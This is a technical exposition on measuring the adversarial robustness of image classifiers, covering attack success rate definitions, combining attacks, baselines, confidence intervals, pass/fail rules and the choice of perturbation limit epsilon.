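For input i, let aᵢ be 1 if the classifier is right before the attack and 0 if it is wrong. Let sᵢ be 1 if the attacked input meets the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let sᵢ⁰ be the result of the same check on the unmodified input. The goal is f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ in an untargeted attack and f(xᵢ′) = tᵢ in a targeted one, where tᵢ is the chosen wrong class. For N inputs, the three quantities are

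$$\text{rate over all inputs} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_i a_i s_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad \text{rise} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(s_i - s_i^0\big).$$

For an untargeted attack, the three figures are 1 − R, 1 − R/A and A − R, where A is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy. A reader who knows A and any one of the three can calculate the other two.

These shortcuts work only if an image the classifier got wrong at first still counts as wrong under attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* ensures this by attacking only the correctly classified images. If a program attacks every image and then scores the results, the attack may accidentally turn some of the original errors into correct answers. If that happened to 20 of the 127 misclassified images, the program would report 478 correct answers, and the shortcut would give an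 ASR of 45.2% instead of the true 47.5%.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had this problem with collections that contained only attacked images. It estimated ASR from the drop in accuracy relative to a similar set of clean images. Over 684 model-attack pairs, the estimates were on average 3.09 points too low. *RoMA* (2025), a paper on tracing malware to the groups behind it, calculates ASR from the two counts of correct answers, so its formula has the same weakness.

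Published definitions don't always match their names. *SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks classifiers of radar images, uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" to mean the flipped share, although an error rate normally covers all inputs. *Quantum Patches* (2026) describes ASR as the percentage of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies, which would be 54.2% here. Its printed formula counts attacked inputs that the model classifies both correctly and incorrectly at once, so it always gives zero. If the formula was meant to require a correct classification of the original input instead, it would give 41.5%.

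The definition hardly matters for a very accurate classifier. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has an error under attack of 50% and an ASR of 49.5%. On CIFAR-100, the robust models in *VanillaBench* average 66.61% clean and 32.12% robust accuracy. A model with those scores would have an error under attack of 67.9% but an ASR of 51.8%.

*RobustBlack* (2024) prefers ASR because robust accuracy mixes a model's robustness with its accuracy before the attack. But ASR can make an inaccurate model look robust. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an ASR of zero, since no perturbation changes its answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a more realistic case in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 models. They trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, and tested both networks with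 AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 41.2% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 73.98% | 48.41% | 34.6% |

The network trained with logit pairing classifies fewer images correctly both with and without an attack, so it is hard to see why anyone would choose it, even though it looks clearly better by ASR.

### What counts as a success

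Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example. Depending on the definition, the prediction for the altered input must differ from the original prediction, the true class of the original input, or the true class of the altered input. The three definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbations are small. In the example of 1,000 images, though, a tester who counts every change of prediction would also count any changes among the 127 original errors, even from a wrong answer to the right one. The rate over all images could then be anything from 41.5% to 54.2%.

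A targeted rate also depends on how the attacker picks the target. Suppose the attack can push an image into exactly one of the nine wrong CIFAR-10 classes. An untargeted attack succeeds on that image, while an attack with a randomly chosen target has a one-in-nine chance. A paper might report the average over all targets, the result for the hardest target, or success on at least one target, which amounts to untargeted success. The choice of denominator also affects the targeted rate. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) divides by all unmodified inputs, so an image that the model already mistakes for the target class can count as a success.

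Lin and colleagues were stricter about the altered image, counting a success only if it still fooled the model after rounding to whole brightness levels. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, but PGD works with fractions of a level, and the researchers noticed that rounding sometimes undid the attack.

If a defence can reject suspicious inputs, the attacker has to fool the classifier and escape the detector with the same input. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) defines the joint success rate as the share of originally correct inputs on which the attack does both. For example, if an attack flips 90% of those inputs and 10% of the flipped ones escape detection, the joint success rate is 9%. When *A Few Large Shifts* attacked its detector with BPDA, the joint success rate was between 76.61% and 79.28%, at a detection threshold that rejected 5% of harmless inputs. A report on such a defence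 needs to include this false alarm rate, because a detector that rejected every input would have a joint success rate of zero.

### Combining attacks and restarts

Testers usually run several attacks, and they have to combine the results input by input. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling. Let sᵢₖ be 1 if attack k succeeds on input i. Over M originally correct inputs, the combined rate is

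$$\text{ASR}_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_k s_{ik}.$$

An input counts as broken if at least one attack breaks it. The common alternative is to calculate a success rate for each attack and report the highest, which assumes the attacker must use the same attack on every input.

If two attacks each succeed on 50% of inputs, the combined rate can be anything from 50% to 100%. Suppose there are four inputs and the first attack breaks inputs 1 and 2. If the second breaks the same two, the combined rate is 50%. If it breaks 2 and 3, the rate is 75%, and if it breaks 3 and 4, the rate is 100%. In general, the combined rate is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the rates.

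Goodfellow also describes an extreme case with n inputs and n attacks, in which each attack succeeds on exactly one input and no two succeed on the same one. Each attack's success rate is then 1/n, or 0.1% for 1,000 inputs, but an attacker who can choose the right attack for each input always succeeds.

In practice, the differences are much smaller. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining results by input but note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result. This was true in experiments by Lin and colleagues, who ran five targeted attacks on several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 16/255. On one network, their own attack found adversarial versions of about 6,405 of the 10,000 test images, more than any of the others. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss found about 6,261, including 164 that their attack had missed. Together, the two attacks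 succeeded on about 6,569 images, a success rate 1.6 percentage points higher than that of the better attack alone.

The same calculation applies to restarts, since each random start is in effect a separate attack. Lin and colleagues tried 20 random starts and found that each one broke a slightly different set of images. A rate from 20 starts is therefore higher than a rate from one, so a paper needs to state how many starts it used.

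Bundling assumes that an attacker can try many perturbations before committing to one, which is easy with a private copy of the model. Goodfellow mentions attackers who can't, such as one who sees the input only moments before having to act, or one whose account the service will close after a few suspicious attempts. The combined rate overstates how often these attackers would succeed, though it still describes the classifier's worst case.

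### Choosing a baseline

An ASR of 47.5% could come from a good defence or a weak attack. The tester needs a baseline to interpret it, and the right baseline depends on what they want to find out.

| Baseline | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Error on unmodified inputs | how many of the errors the attack caused |
| Random perturbations of the same size | how much the attacker gains by choosing the perturbation |
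| An undefended model of the same architecture | how much robustness the defence adds, and at what cost in accuracy |
| An earlier attack on the same model | whether the earlier test overestimated robustness |

The calculation already includes the clean error of 12.7%. Without it, a reader might attribute all 542 errors in the example to the attack, which caused only 415.

#### Random perturbations

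Random noise rarely pushes an input far in a harmful direction, so a classifier can withstand noise and still fail under attack. Zhang and colleagues measured robustness to both on CIFAR-10. For noise, they changed each pixel by a random amount of up to 0.03, close to the usual limit of 8/255, and estimated how often the classifier misclassified an image it had originally classified correctly. The table compares these rates with AutoAttack's success rates on the same networks.

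| Training | Clean accuracy | Errors per random draw | ASR under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 2.36% | 100% |
| On images with random noise | 94.17% | 0.88% | 100% |
| On PGD examples | 83.83% | 0.37% | 44.7% |

Training on noise cut the errors from noise by more than half and did nothing against AutoAttack. Training on PGD examples helped with both.

The raw scores in *PRBench* are not directly comparable because the noise score covers only correctly classified images, while the attack score covers all images. The PGD-trained network scores 99.63% under noise and 46.34% under AutoAttack, but part of that gap arises because the AutoAttack score counts as failures the 16.17% of images that the network misclassified before any perturbation. Of the images it originally classified correctly, it still classifies 55.3% correctly under AutoAttack.

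The ratio of attack success to noise errors is a poor measure of robustness. It is about 42 for the ordinary network and about 121 for the much more robust PGD-trained one, because adversarial training reduced noise errors by a larger factor than it reduced attack success.

A single random draw is also a weak baseline for an attack that computes hundreds of gradients. A fairer comparison gives random search many attempts on each image and counts any error as a success. On the ordinary network, about 10% of the correctly classified images were misclassified in more than 1% of draws. A thousand draws would almost certainly produce at least one error on every one of those images, so a random search of that length would have a success rate of at least about 10%, instead of 2.36%. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 draws per input when using random search to check an attack.

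*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) uses random search to judge the attack rather than the defence. For each image, it trains a small two-class discriminator so that adversarial examples certainly exist within ε. A competent attack should find them almost every time. The success rate of random search shows how hard the task was. If an attack succeeds 100% of the time, that is good evidence that it works on this model when random search succeeds 5% of the time, but very little evidence when random search succeeds 95% of the time.

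#### An undefended model

20-step PGD had an ASR of 96.3% on Mądry and colleagues' normally trained network. Adversarial training of the same network design reduced this to 47.5%, but also lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The high rate on the normally trained network also confirms that the attack works. If PGD had succeeded on only half of the images there too, the 47.5% could not be credited to the defence.

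The undefended model should keep any changes that were made alongside the defence but weren't meant to provide security, such as an extra layer that restores lost accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking this model. If it looks robust even without the defence, one of those changes is probably interfering with the attack.

*VanillaBench*, by Niklas Bunzel, studies how much clean accuracy adversarially trained models lose, using the 186 that RobustBench listed in July 2026. Bunzel compares them with three kinds of reference based on ordinary models. The first comes from public leaderboards: the best model, the median model, and the median of the top ten, each with and without models that used extra training data. The second is the best ordinary model available by the year the robust model appeared. The third is an ordinary model of the same architecture, or of a related one if nobody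 had published a figure for the exact design. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the robust models are on average, with extra-data models included in the leaderboard references.

| Leaderboard and limit | Robust models | Best | Top-ten median | Median | Best by that year | Same or related architecture | Exact architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.79 | 11.41 | 11.92 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
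| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.50 | 7.11 | 7.70 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 27.19 | 24.34 | 29.40 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 16.73 | 9.48 | 17.76 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

A company deciding which classifier to deploy should look at the gap to the best ordinary model, since that is the accuracy it gives up. A researcher measuring how much adversarial training reduces accuracy should compare models with the same architecture. On ImageNet the first gap is more than twice the second, so much of the first gap comes from the better design and training of the best ordinary model.

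Even the architecture comparison is approximate. Only 90 of the 186 models have an exact match, including ten on CIFAR-100, and the ordinary models' accuracies come from published results that used different training methods. *VanillaBench* also compares only clean accuracy and does not attack the ordinary models, so it shows how much clean accuracy is lost with a defence but not how much ASR falls.

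The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* under the ℓ∞ limit is a MeanSparse version of WideResNet-94-16, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best ordinary model has 99.50% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy is 5.90 points, about half the average.

#### An earlier attack

A new result should be compared with the result of the strongest earlier attack. The adaptive attack on the same MeanSparse model lowered its score to 73.10% and raised the ASR from about 19.6% to 21.9%, so anyone who now claims to improve on MeanSparse should use the lower score as the baseline. Carlini and colleagues likewise advise that if a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, future papers should cite 80%.

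AutoAttack is a common baseline for new attacks. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a later attack, Margin Decomposition, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine success rates in tests of generative AI systems, but their reasoning also applies to classifiers. They distinguish the estimate, which is the rate a tester observed, from the estimand, which is the underlying probability the tester wants to know. For the PGD result, the estimate is 415 out of 873. The estimand is the probability that this attack changes the network's classification of a new image of the same kind, provided the network classifies the image correctly before the attack.

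Two attack success rates support a conclusion about which model is more robust if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence: the quantities the rates are meant to estimate (their estimands) must be comparable and relevant to the conclusion. The second is measurement validity: each observed rate must soundly measure its estimand.

Two testers' attack success rates measure different things if one allows ε = 4/255 and the other 8/255, or if one reports targeted success and the other untargeted. The same is true if one averages over all images and the other calculates a rate for each class and then averages those rates, as *SAIPAS* does, which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. Larger samples don't remove any of these differences, since they only make each estimate more precise.

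The rule for counting repeated attempts can greatly change what the attack success rate measures. Suppose a classifier contains a random step and misclassifies a certain perturbed image half the time. For one randomised defence, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Under that rule, the attack would succeed on this image with a probability of about 0.1%. If one error in ten attempts were enough, the probability would be 99.9%.

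Validity is harder to check, because the attack may miss more on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let α be the true share of vulnerable inputs, h the probability that the test detects a vulnerable one, and φ the probability that it wrongly records a success on a robust one. The expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = h\alpha + \varphi(1-\alpha).$$

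For classifiers, φ is usually close to zero, since anyone can run the altered input and see the wrong answer. It can be higher if the test labels contain mistakes, if ε is large enough to change the true class, or if rounding would undo the perturbation.

The detection rate h can vary a lot. Tjeng and colleagues' exact counts on MNIST imply that PGD found 89% of the vulnerable digits on the network trained for ε = 0.1 and 57% on the one trained for ε = 0.4. If two classifiers were each vulnerable on half of their inputs and PGD had these detection rates, the measured ASRs would be about 45% and 29%. The second classifier would look much more robust, although only the attack's effectiveness differed.

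Using the same attack on both models is therefore not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking a test's error rates separately for each system. For classifiers, the true h is rarely available, but a tester can look for signs that h is low on each model. One such sign is that a gradient-free attack finds errors the gradient attack missed.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly valid test covers a limited number of inputs. If M inputs are a random sample and the observed rate is p, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

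$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}.$$

An attack success rate of 47.5% on 873 inputs has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.0169, or about 3.3 percentage points, so the confidence interval runs from 44.2% to 50.8%. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. The full CIFAR-10 test set would include about 8,730 images that the model classifies correctly before the attack, which would reduce the margin to about one point.

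The interval accounts only for random variation in which inputs were chosen. It does not account for adversarial examples that the attack failed to find, so the true share of vulnerable inputs may be well above the upper end. The lower end is more reliable because finding those missed examples could only raise the measured share. With 415 successes in 873 inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that at least 44.8% of such inputs are vulnerable.

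*Beyond Robustness* (2021) measured how much the robustness scores of classifiers based on decision trees vary between similar test sets. It made synthetic versions of the test data and kept those on which the classifier's accuracy stayed roughly the same. For models trained to be robust, the best and worst robustness scores still differed by up to about six points, so similar clean accuracy does not guarantee similar robustness scores.

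#### Paired comparisons

Two attacks on the same model should use the same inputs, because much of the sampling error then cancels. Suppose attack A breaks 415 of the 873 inputs and attack B breaks 393, a difference of 2.5 points. With separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.7 points, so the tester could not say which attack was stronger.

Now suppose both attacks ran on the same 873 inputs, with 385 broken by both, 30 by A alone and 8 by B alone. Only the 38 inputs on which they disagree help show which attack is stronger. If the attacks were equally good, each of these inputs would be as likely to be broken by A alone as by B alone, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 8 would occur about once in 2,000 trials. The margin of error on the difference shrinks to 1.4 points, so A is clearly stronger on this model.

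Comparing two models is slightly harder, because they don't classify the same inputs correctly before the attack. The simplest solution is to compare robust accuracy on the full test set. A tester could also compare the models only on inputs that both classify correctly, but these tend to be easier, and the result applies only to them.

Lin and colleagues used a paired test to evaluate their new attack, which lets the perturbation leave the ε-ball during the search and gradually pushes it back. For each image, they counted successes over all random starts and targets (20 attempts on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet), then compared the counts for two attacks image by image. They repeated this for 16 combinations of dataset, model and ε. Because that many tests would often produce a difference by chance at the usual 5% level, they divided 5% by 16 and required a p-value below 0.003125. Their attack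 beat the best earlier version of Auto-PGD in all 16 cases. When Auto-PGD also used their improved loss, their attack beat it in 11, so the evidence for the new search method alone is weaker than the evidence for the search method and loss combined.

#### Zero successes

An attack that fails on every input tested may still have a true success rate above zero. If that rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n. For 873 inputs, the limit is 0.34%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a success. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million. Twenty restarts on one image don't count as 20 independent trials, because they all depend on the same image.

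The limit applies to the success rate of the attack used. To learn anything about the classifier, a tester also needs to know how often the attack would succeed on a vulnerable one. Kaur divides the probability that an attack fails on an unsafe system by the probability that it fails on a safe one. If an attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failure is nine times as likely on a safe system and is good evidence of safety. If it succeeds equally often on both, a failure provides no evidence. A failed FGSM attack provides little evidence about networks trained on FGSM examples, because FGSM fails on most images whether or not the network is robust.

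Random sampling can also put an upper limit on the share of points around an input that the classifier gets wrong. *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (2024) draws random points near an input until a binomial test can decide whether this share is below a chosen level, such as one in 10,000. If no errors turn up, this takes about 30,000 draws at 95% confidence. Even a very small share leaves the input open to attack, because an attacker needs only one such point.

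### A complete pass/fail rule

A standard or contract might require "ASR at ε below τ", where τ is the highest acceptable rate. With no other conditions, the program that always answers "cat" would pass, and so would a fragile network tested with a weak attack. The tester has to settle everything in the table before running the test, because a developer who sees the results first can pick the settings that give a pass. The right-hand column gives one possible set of choices for CIFAR-10. Both ε and τ need to be justified for the application, and the 50% here is only an example.

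| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | one released set of weights, with all preprocessing and any detector |
| Test inputs | all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with their published labels |
| Minimum clean accuracy | 85% |
| Permitted perturbation | ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, pixels between 0 and 1, fractional brightness levels allowed |
| Attacker's goal | any wrong class |
| Attacker's knowledge | everything, including how the defence works |
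| Attacks | AutoAttack with its standard settings, plus an adaptive attack if the defence has unusual components |
| Check on the attacks | ASR of at least 95% on an undefended model of the same architecture |
| Definition of success | at least one attack or restart turns an originally correct image into an error |
| Denominator | all originally correct images |
| Threshold and decision | pass if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is below τ = 50% |
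| Later evidence | a stronger attack within the same limits reopens the decision |

These choices change the result for the network that Mądry and colleagues released for their CIFAR-10 challenge. It classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 clean images correctly. One run of 20-step PGD gives an ASR of 46.0% with an upper limit of 46.9%, so the network would pass comfortably. AutoAttack gives an ASR of 49.5%, which is still below the threshold, but the upper limit of 50.3% is above it, so the network fails under the rule in the table.

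## Choosing epsilon, and what happens when it changes

A classifier that passes a robustness test at one ε may fail at a slightly larger one, so the choice of limit for a pass/fail rule needs a good reason. Four limits are standard in image research.

| Data | Norm | ε | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, then Croce and colleagues for RobustBench |
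| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | Croce and colleagues for RobustBench |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | Croce and colleagues for RobustBench |

Croce and colleagues took their ε limits from earlier papers, assuming that no change within ε should alter an image's true label. Researchers also justify ε by camera precision, what people can notice, what an attacker can do, and the need for comparable scores, which don't all lead to the same value.

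### Norm and scale

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If an attacker changes every value by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74,$$

which is about 3.5 times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 limit could change all the values by only 2.3 grey levels each, or change 254 of them by eight levels and leave the rest alone. But the same attacker could also change a single value by half the brightness range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Neither limit is simply the stricter one.

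Image size also matters when choosing epsilon. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12.2. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on that image allows an average change of only a third of a grey level.

Epsilon can be applied on the wrong scale when a program rescales the image. Suppose a classifier first divides every pixel value by 0.25. A change of 8/255 to the original image then becomes a change of about 0.125. A tester who applied a limit of 8/255 to the rescaled values would let the attacker change each pixel by only two grey levels instead of eight, and the classifier would look more robust than it is.

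### Sensor precision and the grey image

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier shouldn't respond to differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image can't record them. This argument supports an ε of about one grey level, which they used in their GoogLeNet example, but not 8/255, let alone the MNIST limit of 0.3, which is about 77 grey levels.

The large MNIST limit had a different justification. Nearly every pixel in a digit is either ink or background. At ε = 0.25, a background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.25 and an ink pixel can fall from 1 to 0.75, so the two are still easy to tell apart. The same reasoning would allow any ε below 0.5.

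At ε = 0.5, a classifier can do no better than guess, because an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. Mądry and colleagues rejected an earlier result of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 for this reason. No classifier could achieve that against a competent attacker, and the earlier paper had tested only with FGSM.

The grey image is an extreme case of a general limit. If two images differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, an attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them. If they belong to different classes, the classifier must then get at least one of them wrong. At ε = 0.5, this applies to every pair of images from different classes.

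ε becomes too large for photographs well below 0.5. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit at ε = 0.3, but that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

### What people can see

Mądry and colleagues wanted the permitted perturbations to capture how similar two images look, and they called for better measures of similarity than ℓ∞. ℓp norms are a poor measure of how similar images look to people. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but is usually a large change in every ℓp norm. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have reason to be suspicious.

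Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an example of the opposite error. They replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A classifier that kept its label under every change of this size would call the pineapple a goldfinch. If it changed its label for the pineapple, it would have no guarantee against a harmful perturbation of the same length.

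They also show that the ℓp norms have no easy replacement. If a distance measure always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

### When people change the label

A weaker requirement is that people still give the altered image its original label, even if they can see the change. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST by trying to change the label people would give. For each digit, their program searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to build an altered image within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

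Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of which were unmodified. The table shows how often at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

| Images | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| Unmodified digits | 0% |
| ε = 0.3, altered by the program | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, altered by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, altered by the program | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, altered by hand | 88% |

At the standard limit of ε = 0.3, roughly a quarter of digits can be changed into a different digit, and a better search might find more. The ink-or-background argument fails here, even though ε is below 0.5, because people read the grey strokes as part of the digit. A program could still recover the original digit by setting every pixel above 0.5 to ink and the rest to background.

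A perfect robustness score at these limits would therefore be a fault. One MNIST network was correctly proven to have at least 87% accuracy at ε = 0.4, but the proof counted the original label as right even when the alteration had made it wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested the network on their 100 program-altered digits at that limit. It gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with them on 12%.

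Training against larger perturbations made this problem worse. At ε = 0.3, people had relabelled 21 of the program-altered digits. An undefended network gave the new label to a third of these, and a network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 gave it to none. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so the test set contains nothing like the altered images and ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault. A network can rely on shortcuts that work only on such tidy data. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and hardly changes under perturbations of 0.4, but it is little help in identifying handwritten 8s in general.

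Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied labels on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255. They trained the network that ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, with 73.71% robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of these images.

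The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently changed the image into a recognisable object of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted for networks by extrapolating from training runs of different sizes. So a robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 is probably not a sensible target, but the best network is still well below human accuracy.

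The study had only three participants, all of whom worked on the project. They also made some mistakes on the clean versions, so the attack did not cause every failure to recognise an image. On the other hand, AutoAttack was used only to fool the network. An attack designed to change people's labels, like the one on MNIST, might succeed on more images.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their network's score to 79.49%. This would not be a fair way to rank other networks, because the researchers examined only images that their own network got wrong, and removing some of these could only raise its score. An attack on another network would also produce different altered images, with a different set of invalid ones.

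Larger limits are harder to justify because the perturbation can change what people see in the image. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and another in which 32/255 could turn one class into another. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255 could make a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Kurakin and colleagues ran several of their 2016 tests at that limit.

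### Attackers who ignore the limit

In a security test, ε should describe what an attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found none. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch instead of making tiny changes to someone else's. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

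An attacker may be able to fool a classifier without altering any inputs, by submitting ordinary ones until it gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group misclassifies 12.7% of clean images, while its ordinarily trained counterpart misclassifies 4.8%. Adversarial training therefore makes this attack easier, so that it would take about eight tries on average rather than 21.

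Whether the defence is worth having then depends on how often attacks occur. Let p be the share of inputs that come from an attacker using 20-step PGD. The robust network is more accurate overall if

$$0.873(1-p) + 0.458p \;>\; 0.952(1-p) + 0.035p,$$

which requires p to be above about 16%. Gilmer and colleagues show a similar comparison for another defence, where the break-even point was 7.1%. A calculation like this treats all errors as equally costly, which they seldom are.

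Raising ε would not cover the missing attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry's MNIST network with an attack that could change the background by any amount but had to leave the digit and nearby pixels unchanged. Accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still easy to read. An ε-ball large enough to contain these images would also contain images of other digits. In another test, they drew a random line across the digit, and the median number of tries before the network made a mistake was six.

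Goodfellow co-wrote both this critique and the 2019 guidelines that respond to it. In the guidelines, Carlini and colleagues defend ℓp limits as precise enough to compute with. If a developer claims 60% accuracy at 8/255, anyone can try to disprove it. A claim that a classifier resists "realistic" attacks is much harder to disprove, because people can disagree about what is realistic. A small ε also lets the tester assume that an altered image keeps its label, without labeling thousands of altered images by hand.

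The argument that a classifier's failure within a small ε predicts failure against real attackers follows logically if the real attacker can make every change inside the ε-ball. It therefore holds for someone who uploads an image to a website, because they can set each pixel exactly. A person who puts stickers on a road sign can't control each pixel that a passing car's camera records, so a failure at 8/255 is only indirect evidence that the classifier would fail against them. They can, however, make much larger changes of other kinds.

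Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out in 2018 that progress on the simple problem wasn't carrying over to others. The most successful defences trained directly against the ℓp limit and didn't seem to help against other kinds of change. This is a good objection to using an ℓp score as evidence of security. Gilmer's and Carlini's groups both want anyone who makes a security claim to describe a realistic attacker, and Carlini's group also asks researchers to justify any ℓp limit they choose.

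### Convention

A more modest reason for choosing 8/255 is that a shared limit lets readers compare over a hundred networks without re-running the tests, even if the value has no special meaning. But a conventional ε can be misleading when developers also train at that value. Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks at several limits and found that accuracy on MNIST fell sharply just above 0.3, the value used in training. Testing only at 0.3 would have missed this drop.

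Researchers can check whether a conclusion depends on the convention by repeating experiments at another epsilon. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used 4/255 for its main experiments on medical images and repeated some of them at 8/255. Robust models trained at the larger limit were slightly less accurate on ordinary test images, but the general pattern was the same. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on which of the two limits is used, but it doesn't show which one suits medical images.

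### From one limit to a curve

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose to avoid the choice by measuring robust accuracy at every ε. The result is a robustness–perturbation curve, which starts at clean accuracy and falls towards zero. If dᵢ is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error on input i, and dᵢ is zero when the classifier is wrong to begin with, the height of the curve is

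$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[d_i > \varepsilon],$$

where the symbol 1[·] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise.

With a fixed-ε attack such as PGD, the tester needs a separate run for each point on the curve, or a search over ε for each input. A minimum-norm attack looks for dᵢ directly, so one run gives the whole curve. Scionis's group built such an attack from Auto-PGD.

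1. Estimate the distance to the nearest error by treating the classifier as linear around the input. Under ℓ∞, a two-class linear classifier's distance is its margin divided by ‖w‖₁.
2. Take an Auto-PGD step, with this distance as the temporary limit.
3. If the classifier now makes an error, record the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and reduce the limit towards the size of the smallest one. If there is no error, increase the limit.
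4. Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments to the limit, and return the smallest successful perturbation.

The attack may miss a smaller perturbation, so the measured curve, like robust accuracy measured at a single ε, is an upper bound.

Two hypothetical classifiers show why the curve can matter. The table gives their robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, with ε in grey levels out of 255.

| ε | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
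|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 85% | 70% | 50% | 25% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 88% | 78% | 66% | 54% | 42% | 30% | 18% | 6% | 0% |

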